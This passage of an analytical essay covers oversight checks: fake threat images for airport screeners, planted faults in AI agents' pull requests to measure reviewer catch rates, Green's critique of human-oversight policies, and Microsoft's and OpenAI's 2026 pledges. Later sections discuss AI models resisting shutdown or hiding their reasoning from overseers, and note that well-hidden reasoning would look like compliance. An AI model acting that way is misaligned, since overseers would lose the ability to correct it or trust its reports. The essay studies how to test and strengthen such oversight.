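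Airports respond by adding targets. Software called threat image projection inserts a picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. The machine then displays a message revealing the test and whether the screener spotted the fake item, and records any misses. Screeners therefore see "threats" regularly, and supervisors get each screener's detection rate.

Wolfe and colleagues later tested the principle on 125 newly trained US airport screeners, in a 2013 paper on prevalence effects. The screeners first searched three blocks of simulated bags in which threats were rare, and they got no feedback. In the fourth block, half the bags contained a threat, and screeners learned after each bag whether they had been right. Threats were rare again in the final block, but screeners found more of them than in the first three, which suggests that the effect of the practice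 lasts for at least a short time. Part of the gain came from screeners being more willing to call something a threat, which also tends to produce more false alarms and so more bags to open by hand.

The experiment took place during the screeners' final assessment, so it does not show how long the benefit would last on an ordinary shift. Fake images also do not test the rest of a checkpoint. Leaked results showed in 2015 that US undercover testers had got mock weapons and explosives past airport security in 67 of 70 attempts, although the government had been using fake images for years. Many of those failures may have had nothing to do with X-ray images of bags.

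Another weakness of the screening system is that somebody can turn it off. US authorities did so after the attacks of 11 September 2001 because they feared that fake images would cause delays and panic. They began to restore it in 2003.

The same method could keep other reviewers alert. Anthropic used it once, as an experiment, when it showed testers false permission prompts. A company could use it routinely by planting faults in agents' pull requests and, before the code went into use, removing any that reviewers missed. If reviewers caught 40 of 50 planted faults, their true catch rate would probably be between about 67% and 89%. The company could then promise a minimum catch rate, which would be much easier to check than a promise of "human review".

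In weapons systems, a test like this could cause an accident. The Patriot battery that destroyed a US Navy F-18 in 2003 fired because a false missile had appeared on the system. Any test with a fake target would need a reliable barrier between the operator's approval and the launcher.

### Green's case against human oversight

Ben Green doubts that better-designed checks go far enough. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) examined 41 policies on governments' use of algorithms. Some restrict decisions made without any human involvement, others let officials overrule the algorithm, and the most demanding require "meaningful" human input, often with no criteria for recognising it.

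Green argues that these policies have two flaws. First, research suggests that people cannot do what the policies require, because they are bad at judging when an algorithm is wrong and often override it in the wrong cases. Second, the policies make flawed algorithms seem acceptable. An agency can buy a tool of doubtful accuracy, assign an official to oversee it and describe the result as a human decision. If something goes wrong, the official gets much of the blame, while the agency and the vendor can avoid it.

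Eric Loomis challenged his prison sentence in Wisconsin because the judge had seen a risk score from COMPAS, a commercial program whose maker kept its method secret. In 2016 the state's supreme court upheld the sentence and allowed judges to use such scores, as long as the scores came with written warnings about their limits and did not decide the sentence. The judge's discretion thus helped to justify using a tool that the defendant could not examine.

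The strongest evidence against Green is a study he cites, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), by Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues. It examined child welfare workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who used a risk score to help decide which reports of neglect or abuse to investigate. A technical fault had made the system show some wrong scores. The workers were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong, even though overruling some recommendations required a supervisor's approval. They could check the score against other information about the family. By contrast, commanders told the Israeli officers who spent 20 seconds on each of Lavender's names that they did not need to look.

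Another reply is that the algorithm would still be used if the official were removed. A person refused a benefit may have nobody else to appeal to, and even a distracted official might notice an absurd result. This is a good reason to keep the official until something better exists, but the official's presence may still make the tool look safer than it is.

Green would shift the burden of proof to agencies. An agency would first have to justify using the algorithm at all and show evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public would then review the case, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval. Walter (2023) draws a similar conclusion about European law and would use human monitors only where evidence shows that they prevent harm. *Rethinking the Loop* (Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban, 2025) proposes surrounding an entire public benefits system with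 human oversight instead of adding one person at the end.

These proposals would have stopped some weak checks before they started. But public approval can legitimise a bad system, especially when voters know little about it and the people it harms are few or unpopular. Green's demand for evidence is therefore the more valuable half of his plan. Governments have not widely adopted it. Spatola (2026) reports in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* that a human in the loop is becoming the default safeguard in US public-sector rules.

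### Microsoft's and OpenAI's pledges

In December 2025 Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, promised to stop work on any system with "the potential to run away from us", according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Pledges to Create ‘Human Aligned’ Super Intelligence* (2025). The promise is clear about what Microsoft would do but gives no method for deciding when a system has that potential.

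The draft code of conduct that Microsoft published on 14 September 2026 is more specific. Bishop (2026) reports in *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown* that it forbids the company's models from resisting shutdown or hiding their reasoning. *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*, in THE Journal, adds that a model must fail at a task rather than work around the rules. Revell (2026) reports in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* that the draft is 37 pages long and is meant to guide development from 2027.

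Testers can check whether a model stops when ordered to by giving the order during each of a thousand tasks and counting how often the model continues. The rule on hidden reasoning is much harder to test, because a model that hid its reasoning well would appear to comply. Microsoft would also need to say how many failures it would accept before delaying a release, since a rule that a model must never resist human control leaves open what to do about one failure in 10,000 tests.

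Suleyman called the code a constitution of sorts in an interview with Reuters. Constitutions usually have courts to interpret them and are hard to amend, whereas Microsoft can rewrite its code alone. A public consultation usefully lets outsiders comment on the draft, but they can't veto it. Microsoft also says in its *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* that it has redesigned its internal AI standard so that requirements "can adapt more readily" to new capabilities and risks. Rules for a fast-changing technology need to adapt, but a requirement that is easy to tighten may be just as easy to loosen. Microsoft could borrow from the landmine treaty and promise six months' notice, with reasons, before weakening any rule on shutdown.

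In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and OpenAI call for industry-wide limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. The proposal outlines an evidence gate, in which the limits would rise over time but developers would have to show that their safeguards were sufficient before passing each one. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that the first check would concern how well people can monitor a model, and that OpenAI has not set the threshold or said how a developer would pass.

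A week earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed perplexity as a shared measure (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gives probability *p* to each piece of text that actually comes next, perplexity is the exponential of the average of −ln *p*. A model that always gave the right piece a probability of one in four would score 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely options, and a perfect predictor would score 1. A limit could forbid developers to go below a certain score until they had passed the safety check.

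A limit on perplexity has the great advantage of being a number that anyone with access to the model and an agreed set of unpublished texts could check. But perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, which is only part of what makes it capable. A limit could push companies towards reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by being rewarded for good results, and a developer could then make its model far more capable without breaching the limit. OpenAI would use perplexity alongside other tests, which reduces the problem but makes the result more open to dispute.

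The short commentary *People must remain in control of the future* (Downes, 2026) calls the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is too harsh, because a limit can change and still be binding. The limits on the Trident's automatic landings were binding because British regulators had set the acceptable accident rate beforehand and the airline could not approve itself. OpenAI has not yet set a comparable standard in advance, and only governments are likely to stop it from approving itself.

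OpenAI also says that it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security, even though this hurt its competitive position. In Schelling's terms, a pause that hurts the company is more believable than a statement. Under a shared agreement, each company might be able to hold back without losing ground to the others. OpenAI had also asked for common measurements and protocols for reporting incidents in *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, published in September. Rivals would have good reason to report a competitor that broke the agreement, but less reason to object if they all wanted to raise the agreed limit at the same time.
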